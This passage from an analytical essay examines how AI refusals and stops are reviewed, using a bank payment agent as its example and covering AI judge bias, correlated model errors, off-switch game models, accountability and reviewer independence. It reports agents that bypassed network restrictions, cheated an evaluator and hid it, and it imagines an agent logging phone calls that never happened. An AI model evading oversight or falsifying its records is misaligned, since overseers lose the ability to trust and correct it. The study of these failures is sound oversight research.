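The raw shares exaggerate the gap, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties than users did and so awarded more wins of every kind. The last two rows are a better guide because they compare refusals with ordinary answers and allow for the answer's length, its similarity to the question and the type of answer it was up against. Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges penalised technical refusals more. GPT-4o was as hard on technical refusals as users were, and Llama was harder, so the judges' leniency was limited to refusals that cited ethics or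 safety.

Pasch attributes this to developers training models to value safety, which leads the models to favor answers that signal it. But Pasch did not observe any training, so the study cannot establish the cause. It also does not show which refusals were wrong. A user may resent a refusal that protects somebody else, and Pasch deliberately takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right, so nobody can derive a value of *m* from these results. They do suggest that an AI reviewer would uphold some refusals that users would reject, and that the stated reason for a refusal may affect whether the reviewer upholds it. A reviewer might be more likely to uphold a bank agent's refusal if the agent claims to be protecting the customer from fraud than if it reports an unreadable account number, though Pasch did not test payments.

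Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models, so the current size of the gap is unknown. Two newer studies suggest the question still matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 exchanges and found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal Pasch's judges favoured. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7.1 million responses, used judges from two model families, Llama and Qwen, to reduce "circular bias from shared safety calibration".

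### Whether models favour their own work

Pasch's judges rated answers from a range of models. A system that reviews its own decisions might be more lenient still. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) showed models identical actions, sometimes labelled as their own and sometimes not. The models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, as the bank's agent has when it checks a refusal seconds after making it.

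Related models may not be neutral either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that every judge favoured its own output to some degree. Nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models also showed a preference for output from the same family.

But earlier research probably overstated this favouritism. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right because it got the question wrong. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge still chose the wrong one. Only the difference between this rate and the rate for the judge's own wrong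 answers counts as self-preference.

They applied this test to four earlier studies. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that those studies had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In a reading-comprehension test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5 per cent of the time but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Some bias was real, though, and Google's Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points on a set of open-ended questions.

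This makes the models look less biased without making them better reviewers. A judge that can't do the task will still approve wrong answers, whoever wrote them. The bank might reduce the effect found in *Self-Attribution Bias* by hiding from the agent which refusals are its own. But the agent would still uphold a wrong refusal if it couldn't tell a real landlord from a fraudster. Telling it to reason step by step may not help much either, since Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that this reduced the bias.

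### Whether a different model would help

The bank could instead ask another company's model to review the refusals. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model, reviewing alone, would uphold 10 of the 100 wrong refusals. Only about one wrong refusal will get past both models if their mistakes are unrelated, but all ten will if they make the same mistakes.

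Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

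Using models from different companies made less difference than one might expect. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and nearly seven on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. A bank that pairs the best models from two rival companies may therefore get less independence than it expects.

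Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. It also marked right answers as wrong when its own were wrong, which understated the accuracy of stronger models. So a weak reviewer might uphold the agent's mistakes and overturn some of its correct refusals.

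These were multiple-choice knowledge tests, whereas a payment review has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong about a payment necessarily agree. The bank needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong about the payments that the agent got wrong, and agreement among wrong answers on a multiple-choice test does not provide that number. That agreement is still a reason to measure how much the models' errors overlap before relying on a second model.

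A hiring simulation by the same researchers shows how overlap can affect applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be error. But a customer who appeals from one AI reviewer to the next could likewise find that several reviews amount to little more than one.

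A mixed panel may still be useful. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that juries of smaller models from different vendors can reduce bias. That fits the finding that less accurate models make less similar errors, although each model on the jury will also make more errors.

### What a better-informed reviewer adds

A reviewer with different information can correct errors that another look at the same evidence would repeat. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a simple mathematical model for calculating the value of such a review. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

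The bank's agent faces a similar choice over a doubtful payment. Suppose that sending the payment is worth +10 if it is legitimate and −20 if it is fraudulent, and that the agent puts the chance that it is legitimate at 0.6. Refusing corresponds to switching off, and is worth 0. The expected values are:

- Send the payment: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Refuse it: 0
- Ask a human who knows the truth: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

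On its own, the agent should refuse. A second look at the same evidence is worth nothing, because the agent will still put the chance at 0.6 and refuse again. An employee who phones the customer and learns the truth can release the payment if it is legitimate and block it if it isn't, which raises the expected value to 6.

Asking a human can be worthwhile even if the human makes mistakes. Someone who errs one time in five, whether the payment is legitimate or fraudulent, releases a legitimate payment with probability 0.6 × 0.8 and a fraudulent one with probability 0.4 × 0.2. The expected value of asking is then 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2, compared with 0 for refusing. With these numbers, asking is better than refusing if the human errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the expected value falls to −1, so the agent would do better to refuse the payment without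 asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human whose choice is unrelated to the value of the action cannot improve on the robot's own best choice. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out what the robot should do for any belief it might hold and any pattern of human error.

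In the original game, the human knows everything that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and proves that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the AI can achieve the best possible result without ever consulting her, even though the two share the same goal. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of a payment is in nearly this position. The proof assumes that both sides reason perfectly, but real agents don't, and an employee might notice a blunder in the summary without knowing anything extra.

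More often, each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of an operating system, but only the human knows which version her computer runs. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which gives an expected value of 1.75. If it always asks but can't tell her which code it has, the expected value is 1.

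Handing every decision to a human leads to worse decisions when she lacks information the AI has. Garber and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, because the human can then make the decision alone. In their model, the AI has no reason to mislead her because they have the same goal, but a reviewer of real systems can't assume this.

### Records the system did not write

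OpenAI's agents had been getting round their restrictions for some time before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account of the incident by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

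A reviewer who relied on the agents' own account of such a run might never learn what had happened. This suggests that anyone reviewing a stop needs records that the system under review did not write and could not alter. At the bank, these might include the payment network's log, a statement from the customer or a reply from the receiving bank. The agent's explanation is still worth reading, partly because a mismatch with the other records is evidence of a problem.

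Independent records are of little use unless someone understands them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar requirements from safety engineering. It analyses a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. One hazard it lists is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it. This can happen through ordinary use, without deception. As the agent writes more of the company's code, tests and documentation, the company gradually comes to judge the agent's new work against its earlier work.

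The bank would create the same problem if it recorded every confirmed refusal as proven fraud and then tested the agent against those records. If the agent had wrongly blocked payments to new landlords, the test would count those refusals as correct.

The result of a review also depends on how the evidence reaches the reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a person who reads an agent's explanation before or alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of evaluating the code independently. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers. The bank could reduce the effect by having employees form a view of the payment before seeing the agent's reasons. The analysis also requires that human controllers can see source data that no automated component has filtered, which would prevent the agent from choosing what goes into the file.

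If a company discovers that the system has influenced the evidence, Carlucci and colleagues require the company to quarantine the affected material until it can rebuild that material from independent sources. If the company has already made safety decisions based on that evidence and losses have occurred, it must also identify every assessment that relied on the evidence, invalidate the conclusions, repeat the evaluation with independent criteria and correct the resulting decisions.

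Suppose the bank found that its agent had been logging phone calls to customers that never took place. The bank could no longer rely on any confirmation based on those calls, including those that no customer had challenged. If the calls were the only basis for confirming a refusal, its chance of being right would return to the 90 per cent it was before the review, and the bank would have to look at it again.

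Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that these hazards occur in practice. Their condition that losses must have occurred is also too narrow for refusals, because they define losses as damage to the developer's interests, such as its intellectual property, reputation, revenue or control of its systems. Under that definition, a tenant falling behind on the rent because of a wrongful refusal counts as a loss only if the bank suffers as well. The bank should therefore start repeating its reviews as soon as it finds the false records, because its customers may have been harmed for months.

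## Why the party that confirms must be accountable

If the bank discovers that its agent logged phone calls that never took place, it can repeat the reviews and release the payments. It still has to say who relied on those false records for months and what will happen to that person. A tenant facing eviction over a blocked rent payment could reasonably ask both questions, and the bank can't answer them if nobody was responsible for the confirmations.

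### Explanation and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the explanation and judge it, and the actor may then face consequences.

Bovens argues that being held to account differs from volunteering information because a sanction is possible, even if nobody ever imposes one. Other scholars think explanation and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it also covers ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can still obtain redress. Bad publicity counts as a consequence, and so does a forum's power to block or change the decision.

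Openness alone does not meet this definition. OpenAI published an account of its September 2026 pause, but it gave itself permission to restart. Likewise, a bank that writes to a customer to explain why its agent refused a payment is only providing information. The letter becomes part of an accountability relationship if the customer can take it to someone who can question the bank and obtain redress.

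Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, so applying his definition to a private bank extends it. He argues that accountability concerns past conduct but also affects future conduct, because people anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust what they do. A fraud manager who expects an auditor to reopen some of her confirmations next month has a reason to check them properly today. If she expects no such review, her only stake may be the bank's interest in letting the refusals stand.

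### Whether retraining is a sanction

An AI system such as the bank's agent can write an explanation of every refusal and answer follow-up questions, although its explanations may be wrong. It is harder to see how such a system could face consequences, since it has no salary, licence or career to lose.

One objection is that the bank can retrain or withdraw an agent that confirms badly. Bovens's definition gives this some support, because it does not require the actor to feel anything. He counts organisations as actors, and a company cannot suffer from a fine as a person can.

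But a fine influences a company because the people who run it foresee the cost and try to avoid it. Retraining would work the same way only if the prospect of it made the agent more careful. If it only changes the agent afterwards, it is a repair, like replacing the sensor in a smoke alarm. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested obeyed most requests to stop, which gives little reason to think the threat of withdrawal would deter them.

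Developers might build an agent that does respond to the threat of a penalty. That agent would have a stake in its own confirmations and might uphold bad refusals to protect itself. An employee could do the same, so this does not prove that an AI system could never be accountable. But the bank would have to show that the threat made the agent more accurate.

For now, when an agent is withdrawn, its operator pays to replace it and may lose income. The law can also hold operators to what their systems tell people. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that people could apply for a reduced fare after they had travelled. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case to show that responsibility for a system has to rest with people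 or institutions. If so, a person or an organisation has to answer for each confirmation, even when software does the checking.

### The responsibility gap

It may be unfair to make people answer for what an AI system does. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is held responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that they cannot, in principle, predict how a learning machine will behave, so they cannot be morally responsible or liable for its behaviour. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

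One reply is that people choose to run unpredictable systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when a system acts faster than people can respond, letting it run is a decision to give up control. On this view, the bank can be held accountable for letting an agent with a known error rate refuse payments without an adequate check, even if it did not foresee that the agent would refuse a particular rent payment. The reply is less convincing when the operator could not have known about the risk.

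Another reply is that responsibility includes more than blame. Even if nobody at the bank deserves blame for a refusal, the bank can owe the customer an explanation and compensation. Bovens writes that forums often hold an organisation as a whole to account, without first working out which official did what. This helps with what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. At the bank, a developer trained the agent, a manager set its thresholds and a clerk confirmed the refusal. Holding the bank responsible gets the customer an answer, though it may leave all three employees with little reason to be more careful.

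Matthias's argument is also weaker for confirmations than for the refusals themselves. The clerk reviews a refusal that has already happened, so she does not have to predict anything, and she can lift it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his position as the view that people are less responsible for a technology the less they can control it or intervene. By the same reasoning, a clerk who can intervene is more responsible, provided she had a real chance of finding the mistake. If she sees only the agent's summary and has a few seconds to read it, she is hardly better placed than the operator in Matthias's argument.

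### A record of who decided

A forum cannot hold anyone to account for a stop unless it knows who decided on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations record each consequential decision about advanced AI before acting on it. The table lists the five entries in this record, with a made-up example in which the bank restarts a payment run that its agent had halted.

| Entry | Example |
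|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | The payments team, from the payment network's log |
| Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said | A fraud analyst, who wanted one more test |
| Who decided | The head of payments, who overrode the objection in writing |
| Whether anyone could still stop and undo it | Yes, until the payments settled at 4 p.m. |
| What happened afterwards | Forty customers paid twice; the bank recovered the money |

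An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The supervisor would keep the names of people who had objected confidential, so that junior employees could object without being punished for it.

An organisation could fill in all five entries and still learn nothing, for example by logging an objection when it was too late to affect the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead to challenge it before it is made. They also want records of earlier choices, such as which incidents a company classed as minor, because those choices may have made the final decision inevitable.

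Their most important condition is that the record must be able to change something. A serious failure should trigger a public review, which could lead to a correction, institutional change or a sanction. Otherwise, they write, "the name is decoration". They think the best measure of control is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. The number of stops is less useful, because frequent stops can mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier work was poor.

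Nobody at the bank could write five entries for each of 10,000 daily refusals. For agents that act continuously, Rosenbacke and colleagues add a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. The owner of the bank's agent could then answer for its refusals as a group. Many organisations do not seem to have such owners. In a 2026 survey, 82 per cent found agents running that nobody had approved, although Rosenbacke and colleagues call the figure rough because the survey was done for a vendor of control tools.

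There is little direct evidence that the record would work. Its proponents rely on older practices, such as auditors signing accounts, and concede that the theories they cite do not show that their measures will work. Three of the four proponents also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### The Accountability Proof Block

An AI system with access to a written record could add an approval that nobody gave, and a manager could deny an approval that she did give. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a cryptographic record, called an Accountability Proof Block, for AI agents that have halted and cannot safely restart themselves.

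1. The software that runs the agent estimates how far its behaviour has drifted from a baseline fixed at the start. After a halt, an automatic recovery routine may restart the agent if the drift falls back below a threshold within a set period. If the drift stays above the threshold, or the routine fails, the system may not restart itself or alter the baseline.
2. The system assembles the evidence. This consists of the drift estimate, the time, the cause, a unique event number, and hashes of the baseline and the activity log. (A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does.)
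3. A person on a fixed register chooses one of three outcomes and gives reasons. *Resume* allows one restart within a stated scope, *deny* permanently bars the action, and *recalibrate* allows a change to the baseline.
4. The person signs the evidence and the decision together, using a private digital key that nobody else holds. Any later change to either part makes the signature invalid.
5. A program checks that the signature is valid, that the signatory was on the register and still authorised, that the record is recent, and that nobody has used the event number before.

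For serious decisions, an operator can require signatures from more than one person, for instance any two out of three. Fernandez shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a system without the private key cannot produce a valid approval, and a signatory cannot credibly deny having given one.

The main test used a simulated stack, with a mock language model as the agent and a coded rule in place of the human signatory. Over ten runs of 1,000 steps each, the agent halted 3,812 times. The recovery routine restarted it 2,012 times, and the other 1,800 halts ended in a signed decision.

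With the default settings, the coded rule returned *resume* all 1,800 times. When Fernandez lowered its thresholds, it resumed 1,037 times, denied 727 and recalibrated 36. Both versions passed because the test checked only whether each halt ended in one of the permitted ways. A person who approved every restart without reading it would also have passed. In more than half of the halts, the system itself decided that it could carry on.

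The signature tests were more demanding. The checking program caught all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse a record. When it required two signatures, all 2,000 attempts to pass with only one genuine key failed. Fernandez also submitted one valid approval 1,000 times. The program accepted it every time without the check on event numbers, but only once with it. Without that check, an operator could use a single approval for many restarts.

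Fernandez did use real models to measure how long agents take to drift. Five of six open models crossed the threshold after an average of 151 to 264 steps, and the sixth did not cross it in 500. He suggests setting the waiting period in step 1 between three times the standard deviation of a model's drift time and half its average drift time. For the fastest model, that range is about 3 to 75 steps. A shorter period sends more halts to a person, so the operator can strongly influence how many a person sees.

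### What a signature does not prove

The evidence in the block still comes from the system. A signature proves that nobody has changed the evidence since the person signed, but the evidence may already have been false. Fernandez's proof against forgery allows for an attacker who can write any evidence. Such an attacker cannot sign, but could give false evidence to an honest person who can. If the bank's agent invented a phone call, the hash would match the false log, so the signatory would still need independent records.

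A dishonest signatory or a thief with a stolen key also passes every check. Fernandez says so, and describes the block as a means of accountability, not access control. Requiring several signatures makes fraud harder, but two employees with the same manager may both sign because their manager wants them to. An employee of the operator can be accountable for a decision without being independent.

By Bovens's definition, the block is only part of an accountability relationship. It records who decided and why, but someone still has to read those reasons, question them and be able to act on a bad answer.

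### Rubber stamps and scapegoats

The main objection to naming a responsible person is that they may approve whatever the system presents and then take the blame for its mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that people who lack adequate evidence, time and powers risk becoming "moral crumple zones", which absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If one bank employee had to sign off all 10,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, she would have less than three seconds for each. She would be held responsible for every mistake, including many she had no time to find.

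Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, oversaw a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action, a second decided only on those an AI model flagged, and a third set rules in advance for which actions to allow, forbid or ask about.

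| Method of control | Average number of requests for approval | Share of unauthorised actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| AI model screens first | 10.0 | 46% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 60% |

The first group still blocked most of the unauthorised actions, so participants were not approving everything blindly. But they let many through, and spent an average of only about eight seconds on each decision. The screening model had flagged all seven unauthorised actions, so in the second group a participant had approved every one that went ahead. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

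The study has limits as evidence about confirming stops. Participants approved actions in advance, in a simulation that lasted minutes. Some of the unauthorised actions may have been welcome, since 88 per cent of the group that approved everything allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising. Nobody had to justify a decision or face consequences for a bad one, so the results don't show how accountable reviewers would behave.

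There is more research on people working with AI in general. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Checkers sometimes miss the AI's errors and sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Repetition probably makes reviewers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. The second is likely to be clicking "approve" by habit by the three-hundredth request, which may be a harmful one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers may gradually lose the skills they need, and that an organisation may not notice until something fails. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI developers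 Anthropic and Perplexity have both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability.

Poor review has a large effect when an agent works through a long task. Li and colleagues model a task of 100 steps, in which the agent gets each step right at least 95 per cent of the time as long as the earlier steps were right. Someone checks the work every 13 steps, or eight times in all, and never spoils correct work. If the checker corrects a share *q* of the faulty work, then:

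Highest possible chance that some check leaves an error in place = 1 − (0.51 + 0.49 × *q*)⁸

Here 0.51 is the chance that 13 steps in a row are correct. The result is about 4 per cent if *q* is 99 per cent, and about 82 per cent if *q* is 60 per cent, which is roughly the share of unauthorised actions that Yan's first group blocked.

### Making the review count

One way to improve review is to send people fewer requests. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. This makes sense if fatigue is the main problem, but in Yan's experiment, people who received fewer requests did not block more of the unauthorised actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens after 300 requests.

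Another is to give reviewers more to do than say yes or no. Amazon's agent service can hand an action back to a person, who adds information or changes the details before it goes ahead. Other designs let people review an agent's whole plan or have the agent flag irreversible steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so the bank should withhold the agent's decision, as well as its reasons, until reviewers have formed theirs.

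Consequences for the reviewer can improve review or distort it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people with too much personal exposure choose the decision that is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. If the bank disciplines an employee for releasing a fraudulent payment but never for delaying someone's rent, she has good reason to uphold every refusal, so the bank would need to count both mistakes against her. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want reviews to judge how someone decided rather than the outcome, so that a person who weighed the evidence and answered the warnings has a defence even if the result was bad.

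The bank should check whether all of this works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct testing. The bank could test its own review by mixing refusals it knows to be wrong into each employee's queue and counting how many she upholds. An employee who upholds far more of them than her colleagues do may have to answer for it, but if all the employees uphold most of them, the manager who set their workload should answer for it instead.

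## What makes a reviewer independent

An employee who has to answer for her confirmations may check the bank's refusals more carefully, but she still works for the bank. Her manager sets her targets and decides on her promotion. An outside reviewer could avoid these pressures, but companies call some outsiders independent even though they choose them, pay them and can dismiss them.

### Five questions about a reviewer

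Anyone who can read the relevant contracts and budgets can test a claim of independence by asking five questions:

1. Who appoints the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. Who can dismiss the reviewer?
4. What can the reviewer see?
5. What can the reviewer order?

The first three answers show whether the reviewer can safely disagree with the operator, and the last two show whether that disagreement would be well informed and have any effect. A retired judge with a private income could be wholly independent of the bank, but her review would be useless if the bank showed her only the agent's summaries and ignored her rulings.

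NASA applies a three-part test to the people who check software whose failure could endanger astronauts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a separate team does the checking, with its own managers and its own budget. Engineers call these technical, managerial and financial independence.

Each part of independence prevents a problem that the others don't. Suppose the bank hires new people to review its agent's refusals. They have technical independence, because they did not build or tune the agent and can form their own view of each payment. But if they report to the head of payments, she can tell them to hurry up or to drop a line of inquiry. Even if the bank put them under a different manager, she could still shrink the team after a month of unwelcome findings if their salaries came out of her budget.

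NASA's checkers are still part of NASA, so a team can pass this test without leaving the organisation. That is enough when the danger is a project manager who wants to finish on time, but not when the whole organisation has a stake in the result, because separate managers and budgets inside one company usually come under the same chief executive. Whoever reviews a stop that threatens a company's main product therefore has to be separate from the whole company.

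The table applies the five questions to six possible reviewers. It shows typical arrangements, and a contract or law could change many of the answers.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and can dismiss it | Who pays | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model | Operator | Operator | Whatever the operator feeds it | Only what the operator's software lets it block |
| Internal safety team | Company managers | Company | Most internal records | Usually nothing, since managers can overrule it |
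| Board committee | Company's board | Company | Mainly what managers report | A stop, if the board gives it that power |
| Hired auditor | Company | Company | What the contract allows | Nothing, though it can report or resign |
| Embedded evaluator (an outsider working inside the company) | Company | Company, or the evaluator's own donors | Some or most of what employees see | Nothing, though it can publish within limits |
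| Public supervisor | Government | Government, or a levy on the industry | What the law entitles it to see | What the law allows, up to withdrawing a licence |

A second model does worst on the first three questions, even if it comes from another company and makes different mistakes. The bank can try several models and keep the one that upholds the most refusals. An internal safety team sees much more than most outsiders, but managers can disregard it, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did over adult content. A board committee is the only internal candidate that might overrule the chief executive, but its directors may want the product on sale, and they depend on managers for most of what they know.

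The public supervisor is the only candidate that does not depend on the company for its appointment or pay, but this does not guarantee a good review. Semafor reports that the US government asks AI companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but does not plan to publish the framework it uses to assess the models' cybersecurity risks. Without the published framework, it would be hard for a company to show that a delay was wrong, or for the public to show that an approval was.

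### Who decides at AI companies now

AI companies make most of these decisions themselves. OpenAI ordered its own training pauses in 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In July it also suspended internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed.

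These stops probably went against OpenAI's commercial interest, but they do not show that the company would stop whenever it should, or wait long enough before restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has a stake in how that lead is judged.

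The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which outsiders can examine. Sawaf objects that under this policy and OpenAI's equivalent, the company sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. He considers both policies good internal risk management, but not governance.

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump used the accord to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said it agreed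 under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. A board committee with a clear power to halt training would be a real change, but a company could keep its promise with a committee that only receives reports.

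The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows how little power outsiders have had. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two people from METR and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, having first been invited for two. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators could publish what they found but could not order OpenAI to stop anything. The attack was already over, so the power to halt the agents would not have prevented it, but a say in which training and tests could restart might still have been useful.

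### What embedded evaluators may see and do

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents.

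Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this plan with bank supervision, which Anthropic used as its model, and find three things missing. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, has a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. In their view, an evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish is an auditor rather than a supervisor.

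Even the right to publish was in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, citing two unnamed people, that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

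Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the laboratory. They would want to avoid a repeat of what happened at Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions. Andersen signed Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed. Accenture may do careful work, but an unfavourable report could lose it much more business than the evaluation contract.

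The arrangement with METR is stronger. On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly disclose removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

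OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
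- METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

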